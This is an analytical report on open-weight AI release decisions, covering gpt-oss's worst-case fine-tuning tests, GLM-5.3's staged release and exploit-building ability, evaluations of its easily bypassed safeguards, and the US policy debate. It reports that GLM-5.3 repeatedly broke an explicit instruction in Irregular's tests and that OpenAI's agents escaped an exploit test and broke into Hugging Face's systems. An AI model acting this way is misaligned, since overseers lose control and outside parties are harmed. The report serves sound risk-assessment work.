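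An absolute limit stops the sequence only for developers who observe it. Under a rule like OpenAI's, a careful company would hold back the fifth model. If a less careful company published a model scoring 60 anyway, the careful company's model would add nothing by the marginal comparison, but publishing it would still breach the absolute limit. Developers need to decide in advance which test takes priority. OpenAI did not have to address this in its published reasoning because gpt-oss passed both.

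The open models available for comparison improved during OpenAI's review. The team first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the review, and OpenAI then relied on them to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do. That conclusion may well have been correct, but it was easier to reach than it would have been a few weeks earlier. OpenAI gave no figure for what would count as significant, and Mowshowitz thought one biology result looked like a potentially substantial jump.

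One reply to the objection is that withholding gpt-oss would have prevented little if the Chinese developers would have published equally strong models anyway. Mowshowitz accepts this for direct misuse but argues that gpt-oss could speed up OpenAI's rivals, who could train their own models on its output and learn from OpenAI's methods. The ratchet is most worrying where releases help or encourage the next developer in this way, and no test of a single model can measure that effect.

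Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. A simple version would be a fixed baseline. In the example, a rule that no model may score more than ten points above the starting level of 40 would have stopped the third release. Somebody would have to choose the starting date and persuade competing companies to keep to it.

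OpenAI's threshold for High is an absolute limit, but it is useful only if the company leaves it in place. METR recommends publishing such thresholds, or at least sharing any changes with outside reviewers before testing starts. Either step would let others see whether OpenAI changes the limit as models improve.

### Who has followed OpenAI's example

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the same models fine-tuned to classify content. The company did not repeat the worst-case tests, reasoning that the new models had received no additional training data on biology or cybersecurity and that the August results still applied.

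Outside researchers have measured the same kind of risk in other companies' models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They found that the dangerous capabilities this exposed increased with model size. Their results suggest that testing only the released version will become more misleading as open-weight models grow. Both model families were already public, so the findings came too late to affect those releases.

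Z.AI has endorsed worst-case testing. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, calls testing under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Z.AI also had security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing the model's weights. It is unclear how many other developers have adopted worst-case testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, praised the gpt-oss tests but noted that OpenAI had once promised equally rigorous testing for all its leading models, then failed to do it and quietly dropped the commitment.

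The method can show that a model is too dangerous to publish, but it doesn't make the model safer. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High if progress continued. They thought developers would then need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and society would need better defences against biological and cyber attacks.

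## GLM-5.3: a staged release of a model with strong hacking ability

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and warned that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.AI said these abilities called for caution and held back the weights for about two weeks while security specialists tested the model, then published them. OpenAI, by contrast, had published gpt-oss after concluding that even a maliciously modified version stayed below OpenAI's danger threshold.

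Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.AI in Beijing in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion. By July it was worth about $65 billion, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models. Z.AI answers to shareholders, unlike the universities and non-profits behind BLOOM, OLMo and Apertus.

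### Two weeks between the announcement and the weights

Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.AI's interface from the day of the announcement. KrASIA reports that Z.AI limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme. The partners worked with the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI published the weights on Hugging Face about two weeks later.

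The testers included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the trials found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. It describes more than 1,000 of them as medium to high risk, while Axios describes a similar number as high or critical. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.AI also opened OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. Defenders could therefore use the model before attackers could download it.

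*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections Z.AI added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training would stay with a downloaded copy, and Z.AI acknowledged in August that it could not control how people used or modified the model once it was published.

A researcher at Concordia AI, the Chinese safety organisation, said this was the first case they knew of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, so it is not an independent observer, but the delay seems to have been a real change in practice.

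The staged release had several weaknesses as a safety measure. Z.AI announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that it planned to use the tests to improve the safeguards, not to decide whether to publish. Z.AI also chose the testers. Two weeks is a short time for repairs, since security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it, and users then have to install the fix. The delay also seems to have covered only the main model. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI had already published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while those of the larger one were still unreleased.

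### How large the model is, and who can run it

Sources give different sizes for GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) puts the base model at 700 billion parameters, probably a rounded figure. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion. DeepLearning.AI gives the same total and reports that the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters.

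The model's size affects who can misuse it. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 750 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. A rented server with eight high-end processors can hold them and would cost about $24 an hour, at $3 per processor-hour. A criminal group could afford that, though setting up the server takes some skill. The model card also lists 37 compressed versions made by others, which need less memory but usually lose some ability.

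### A large gain from post-training alone

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published on 16 June, and all the improvement came from post-training. Z.AI trained the model on long tasks in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, and a separate program graded the results. Some of the tasks rewarded the model for finding security flaws. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.AI meant to make the model better at finding flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. Z.AI wrote in the model card that this ability developed "faster than we expected".

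An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to make software do something its owner does not want. Finding a flaw helps defenders and attackers alike, because either can act on the discovery. A working exploit is more useful to attackers, although defenders sometimes build one to prove that a flaw is serious. Z.AI's tests cover both abilities:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
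| CyberGym: finding known flaws (% of 1,507 tasks) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: building exploits (score out of 100) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: exploits built within six hours (of 869 tasks) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a closed OpenAI model. GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them.

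DeepSeek's latest open-weight model had already scored 83.3% on CyberGym, and GLM-5.3 scored only about one point more. On ExploitBench, however, GLM-5.3 scored 22 points more than Kimi K3, another open-weight model. If Z.AI had judged marginal risk as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, it would have found a small increase in the ability CyberGym measures and a large increase in the more dangerous ability ExploitBench measures.

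The jump from GLM-5.2 also shows that a test of a published model can miss how much further training would improve it. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 on ExploitBench in June. Two months later, further training of the same base model had more than doubled that score. Z.AI needed considerable computing power and skill to do this, but anyone with comparable resources could have started from the same downloadable weights. OpenAI tried to cover this possibility in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss.

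### CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025. That year it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests, and some of the largest gaps were in hacking and software engineering, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

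Its report on GLM-5.2, from July 2026, explains the method. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It tested American models with their outside filters switched off, so that it could measure what they were able to do instead of what their developers allowed. To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI estimates an overall ability for each and places it on a scale where

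odds of solving a task for model A ÷ odds for model B = 10^(d/400)

and d is the difference between their abilities in points. If model B solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task about 91% of the time.

On this scale GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. It was still well behind the strongest closed models:

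| Test (score out of 100) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (capture-the-flag challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It awards points for each of 16 signs of progress towards complete control of the program.

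CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step, because nothing in the requests sounded criminal. CAISI did not test versions with the refusals removed, so the results measure only how well the safeguards resist prompts, as NIST (2026) notes.

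CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not take complete control of the program in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. The two organizations scored Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same test. Z.AI later published nearly the same figures for both models, which makes its score for GLM-5.3 easier to believe.

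CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were released, and found that the model was better at hacking than any other open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

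Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic considered able to build sophisticated exploits from beginning to end on its own. In April 2026, Anthropic announced the model and gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3 on 29 September. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

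These are success rates of about 12% and 14%. A gap of six successes in 410 attempts could easily arise by chance, so the test shows that the models are close but not which is better. Their ExploitBench scores are also close. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2 in July, and Z.AI scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4. The two organisations used different set-ups, but three sets of tests would be unlikely to give such similar results if the models were far apart in ability.

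Fasano and colleagues also tried simple ways of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they added that defenders can benefit from it too.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous, and it also chose the tests. But its exploit result is hard to dismiss as self-serving, because a free Chinese model nearly matched one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The safeguard result also agrees with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build an exploit.

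Part of the difference between Claude's safeguards and GLM-5.3's would have appeared with any open-weight model, however carefully its developer had trained it to refuse. This is because Claude's protection includes filters on Anthropic's own computers, which a downloaded model lacks. Better refusal training would mainly have stopped people who lack the skill to modify the weights, or who use GLM-5.3 through somebody else's service.

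### A model that recalled answers and broke instructions

In October, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran GLM-5.3's published weights through 13 harder tasks based on real incidents. In each, the model had to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the tasks and completed three at least once. No open-weight model had done better in Irregular's tests, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

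Succeeding "at least once" is a low bar because it shows that the model can carry out an attack, but not that an attacker could rely on it. However, an attacker who runs the model privately can try as often as their hardware budget allows.

Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs examined, the model had used code it memorized in training. Spotting a change from a memorized original is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Memorization could also inflate scores on tests such as CyberGym, which uses known flaws. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code in the same way. The flaws that Z.AI's partners confirmed in current software are better evidence that GLM-5.3 can find new ones.

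In another test, Irregular explicitly forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. This also matters to legitimate users, such as a company that lets GLM-5.3 search its network for weaknesses and needs it to stay within set limits. Irregular advises testing whether the model does this before giving it more freedom.

### How researchers measure the capability gap

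The capability gap is how many months the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Researchers estimate it by finding the earliest closed model that performs about as well as a given open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI published its first such estimate for hacking in July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

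AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks that each required a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally needed an expert with more than ten years of practice. Each model had five attempts at every task.

The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs.

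| Model and release | Short tasks: comparable closed model | Gap | "The Last Ones": comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its summary leaves out DeepSeek's result on the range. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not the best closed model of its time at hacking, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on that test.

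The open-weight models also cost much less to run at their developers' advertised prices. One long run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. Low prices matter most for tasks that a model sometimes completes, because repeated attempts don't help if the model can never manage one of the steps.

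AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. It also notes that the ranges are easier to attack than a well-protected company, since they have no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI ran fewer ranges than short tasks and trusts their results less. When a model stalls halfway through a range, the testers cannot tell whether it lacks hacking knowledge or loses track of a long plan.

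Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances AISI had ever measured. The most important caveat to AISI's July estimate was that it could not show whether open-weight models would match these advances as quickly as they had matched earlier ones. There is now partial evidence from GLM-5.3, which was about level with Mythos Preview at building exploits and whose weights came out nearly five months after Anthropic announced that model. The gap looks longer on Irregular's scenarios, because the progression Irregular saw in GLM-5.3 had begun among closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

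Later estimates also differ. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka used a general index of ability, not a hacking test, so comparing the two figures does not show whether the gap in hacking narrowed.

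Any such figure also depends on which closed models the researcher counts. Raschka compares models that the public can use. The gap is longer if measured from the day a laboratory first has an ability, or first gives it to selected partners. Together, the estimates suggest that hacking abilities have recently reached open-weight models about four to seven months after closed ones, and sometimes later for long attacks.

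### Why the gap gives defenders time

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. While only closed models have a new ability, their developers can give it to defenders and try to keep it from criminals. Defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws that such a model would find, and to get the fixes installed. The clearest example is Project Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

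Suppose a closed model that can find a certain class of flaws comes out in January, and an open-weight model matches it in June. If a software maker gets access in February, finds a flaw in March and publishes a fix in April, its customers have two months to install it. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year will probably still be exposed in June. Shortening the gap between the two releases from seven months to four would make little difference to that hospital, which would be late either way, but it would expose many organisations that update every few months.

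The preparation time helps less if few organisations have access. A small company outside the trusted programme has to wait for others to find and fix flaws in the software it uses, and nobody else will check the software it wrote itself. It may not be able to check that code with a model of this kind until the open weights are released, the same day attackers get them.

Z.AI's delay gave defenders two weeks on top of the several months they already had. The extra time would have been more useful if the partners had tested the software that attackers were most likely to target and if its makers could release fixes quickly. But it could not replace the earlier months, when many defenders had no access to Mythos Preview.

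Some writers think preparation is the only policy that can work. A commentary published on Lawfare argues that governments should plan for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should put more effort into tightening security than into controlling models. This may be right in the long run, but delay can still be useful in the meantime because it gives people time to tighten security.

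### Attacks after the release

Fears about Z.AI's models began before GLM-5.3. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that security researchers expected GLM-5.2 to make advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that criminals could use a model they ran privately at many stages of their work, with small teams directing groups of hacking agents. After the announcement of GLM-5.3, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which like Anthropic competes with Z.AI, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

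In October Nathan Lambert, the former OLMo researcher, argued that the serious attacks people had predicted had not appeared. By then the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for one to two months. Lambert's argument is fair evidence against the idea that publishing such a model causes immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about slower effects, because attackers need time to build tools around a new model and victims often discover a break-in months later.

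The evidence changed in the following weeks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with access to illegally resold models. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

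The British agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Lambert was therefore right that there was no new kind of attack, but an increase in ordinary attacks can still do a lot of damage. Most organisations do not follow good practice everywhere, and an attacker who can try thousands of them needs to find security gaps in only a few.

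### Defensive uses

The best-documented defensive use of a Z.AI model also involved OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their ability to build exploits and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported that safeguards prevented leading American models from helping Hugging Face investigate, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigators have to examine malicious code and reconstruct what the intruder did, and a filter cannot easily distinguish their requests for help from an attacker's.

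This is a strong argument for giving defenders a capable model without such filters, but a weaker one for giving it to everyone, because a developer could give verified incident responders an unfiltered model under structured access. But they would need that access before an attack, since a company in the middle of a break-in cannot wait days for approval. Open weights also let the victim keep its logs, which may contain customers' data, on its own computers.

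Z.AI's partners found the flaws through controlled access, before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Their discoveries are evidence for giving capable models to defenders, but the partners could have made them even if Z.AI had never published the weights. The benefits that depend on publication are lower cost, privacy and use by people Z.AI would not have selected.

### What can be traced to GLM-5.3

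Public evidence links GLM-5.3 to test results and to flaws that its partners found, but not to any particular attack on a real victim. Axios reported that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but researchers described that attack in the week GLM-5.3 was announced, before its weights were public. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, not GLM-5.3. The British and American warnings concern AI tools in general, and the British one covers illegally resold access as well as open models.

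To attribute the increase to GLM-5.3, investigators would need to know which model the attackers ran and whether the attackers would have failed with another. The timing suggests a link, since the weights came out at the end of August and the British agency dates the increase from September. But Kimi K3 had been due out a month earlier, DeepSeek updated its model in August, and criminals were getting better at using all of these models.

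They may rarely learn this, because an attacker's private copy sends no records to Z.AI, and the victim normally sees the attack but not the software that planned it. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that nobody has misused GLM-5.3. In tests, GLM-5.3 added little to open-weight models' ability to find known flaws, so its effect should show most in attacks that need a working exploit for a difficult program. The attacks that the British agency described mostly do not seem to be of this kind, and good security practice would have stopped them.

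### Applying the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework for deciding when and how to release open-weight models. It covers only models whose dangerous abilities approach those of the best models, so that smaller projects do not face the same burden. Tse and colleagues estimate the likelihood and severity of harm by looking at four dimensions: where people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the result. Publishing weights changes some of these much more than others, as GLM-5.3 illustrates:

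| Dimension | While Z.AI controlled access | Once the weights were public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Z.AI's servers and partners' controlled systems | Any suitable server in any country |
| Threat source | Customers whom Z.AI could monitor and ban | Anyone with the skill and money to run a copy |
| Enabling capability | Close to Mythos Preview at building exploits | The same, plus anything that fine-tuning adds |
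| Societal resilience | Partners had started reporting flaws | Many flaws probably still awaiting repair |

Tse and colleagues take their limits from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. A yellow line is an early warning that stronger safety measures are needed, and a red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept. The lines create three zones. A developer can release a model with routine precautions in the green zone, needs to add stronger protection and control access in the yellow zone, and should stop in the red zone.

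Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set lower limits for open-weight models. A closed developer's filters and monitoring reduce some of the risk, so an ability that is acceptable in a model served through an interface may be unacceptable in one that people can download. They also want a model's abilities to trigger closer evaluation earlier if its developer plans to publish the weights.

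In August Z.AI treated GLM-5.3 much like a model in the yellow zone, limiting it to selected partners and controlled environments and adding extra safeguards. Two weeks later it removed the controls on access. Under the framework, this would have been justified if the tests had shown the model was safe enough without those controls. The later results suggest it was not, since Irregular met no refusals and Anthropic got past the safeguards in most of its attempts. Z.AI could have kept selling the model through its interface while it worked on the problem.

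Z.AI could reply that defenders gained from the release, that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's model were already available, and that another developer would soon have published something similar. These points are relevant under the framework, which weighs the benefits of openness against marginal risk. They are convincing for finding flaws, where GLM-5.3 was barely ahead of other open-weight models, but much less so for exploits, where its lead was larger. Another company might have closed that gap within months, but defenders could have used that time.

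Tse and colleagues leave the risk of losing control of a model out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open weights increase this risk. That omission is questionable because GLM-5.3 tends to break instructions, and Z.AI cannot correct this fault in copies that people already have. Tse and colleagues do recognise, under accidents, that a flaw in an open-weight model can spread to everything people build on it.

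## The American dispute over restricting open weights, 2023 to 2026

Americans have twice argued over whether their government should restrict open-weight models. In 2023 and 2024, the argument was mostly among researchers, about dangers that future models might pose. It resumed in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American ones. By then open-weight models could do serious hacking, and officials were at least as worried about competition with China as about safety.

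### The case for holding some models back

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some models would soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They were concerned with models that match or outperform humans across a broad range of mental tasks. They accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm in software and AI, and thought the models of 2023 probably could not yet cause extreme harm, such as a biological attack.

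Seger and colleagues argued that the success of open-source software is a poor guide to AI. A programmer who finds a flaw in an open-source program can usually repair it and share the fix, so publishing the code tends to help defenders more than attackers. They expected the balance to shift towards attackers as models improved, for four reasons:

- Users can disable a model's safeguards and fine-tune it to add dangerous abilities.
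- Attackers with the weights can find weaknesses that they could not easily have discovered otherwise.
- Research on a model's faults takes a lot of time and money, and the faults often have no simple repair.
- A developer cannot make people install a corrected version, and anyone who wants to exploit the fault has a reason to keep the old one.

Seger and colleagues also argued that other methods could serve many of the same goals, though they acknowledged that these methods have shortcomings. Developers could give auditors and researchers structured access, organise secure collaborations, and involve more people in decisions about AI. Involving more people in decisions seems the least reliable, because companies would have to agree to share choices they could make alone.

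Some developers have since done what the paper recommended. OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Seger and colleagues also wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough, for example through liability law, licensing or fines. The US government has not done this for open weights.

### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

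Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, examined how much danger open models add to what already exists. They proposed six steps for assessing any kind of misuse. For fraudulent emails written to deceive a particular person, the steps would be:

1. Identify the threat: fraudsters use an open model to write convincing emails.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Fraudsters already write such emails by hand or with closed models.
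3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and browser warnings.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, for example that emails written with open models deceive more people despite these defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, perhaps with better filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether fraudsters will bother to run their own model.

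Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven published studies on whether each dealt with these steps fully, partly or not at all. The studies covered fraudulent emails, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered every step. The other six were incomplete, including the paper by Seger and colleagues, which Kapoor's team assessed on cyberattacks.

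Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase the risk. They also applied the framework to two cases, and found little marginal risk from open models that search for software flaws and considerable risk from those that make sexual images of people without consent.

The conclusion about software flaws is out of date, since GLM-5.3 has nearly matched a closed model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The framework allows for this because its fourth step calls for current evidence. The more lasting disagreement is over the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues expect people who claim a danger to show that open models add to it. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the danger before publishing, because they cannot undo a release. The disagreement matters most for a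 new model, when there is little evidence either way.

### Why NTIA recommended monitoring

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, carried out the study. It collected more than 300 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024.

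NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and not restrict them yet. It thought the evidence did not justify restrictions but did not rule out a future need for them. Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA compared the risks of open weights with those of closed models and other existing technology. It also expected open weights to help smaller companies compete and researchers study safety.

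Under the monitoring plan, the government would collect evidence through research and testing and compare it with indicators of danger. If the risks grew, it would act, possibly by limiting access to weights.

This was a sensible policy for 2024, but it depended on the government deciding in advance what would lead it to restrict weights. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and six months later the administration adopted a plan that encouraged open models. CAISI's tests of Chinese models now provide much of the evidence NTIA wanted, but the government has still not published the level of ability at which it would impose restrictions.

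### Kimi K3 and the threat of restrictions

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the model ranked third on one general index of models' abilities and second on another. Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 trailed the most powerful closed models.

According to PPC Land, reports emerged within days that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models, including a ban on American companies using them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were possible, as were additions to the Entity List, which names organisations that cannot receive controlled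 American technology without a licence. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that an official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed the claim about the chips.

Huang then led an open letter, dated 24 July, against restricting open weights. PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270, including EleutherAI, Hugging Face and most of the largest American technology companies.

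The signatories asked the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They defended distillation as a common technique. They accepted that some companies use it unlawfully to copy closed models, but wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies for that.

### Anthropic's reply

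Anthropic was the only leading American AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a 27 July reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei's main argument against a ban was that it would miss the people it should stop. Criminals who want to attack a hospital are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses, and a foreign army can use a powerful model whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Amodei proposed three other measures:

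- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation**, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- **Mandatory safety testing.** Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have them tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

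Amodei and the signatories agreed on more than their public quarrel suggested. Both opposed a general ban on open weights and wanted targeted action against unlawful distillation. They disagreed mainly about mandatory testing and whether open weights help defenders more than attackers.

### What each company stands to gain

The companies' positions also affect their profits:

| Company | Position on the letter | Commercial interest |
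|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led it | Sells chips to people who run open-weight models and to those who train them |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Rent out computers on which customers can run any model |
| Google and OpenAI | Signed | Sell closed models, but also publish open-weight ones |
| DoorDash (food delivery) | Signed | Can buy AI more cheaply when models compete |
| Anthropic | Declined | Sells closed models that cheap open ones undercut |

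Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia also has about $800 million invested in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Stricter chip controls would cost Nvidia sales, while controls on chips and distillation would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote the reply. He rejected the accusation that the company was trying to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

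Self-interest explains Google's and OpenAI's signatures less well, because cheap open-weight models threaten their main products too. But signing a letter requires little of a company. Uren also cites a source close to the administration who told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. The source was anonymous and the account does not name the laboratories, so it is weak evidence about any one company.

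### Defence against attacks

The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless of the law, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Their best example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The model helped the company work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which Hugging Face said would usually take days.

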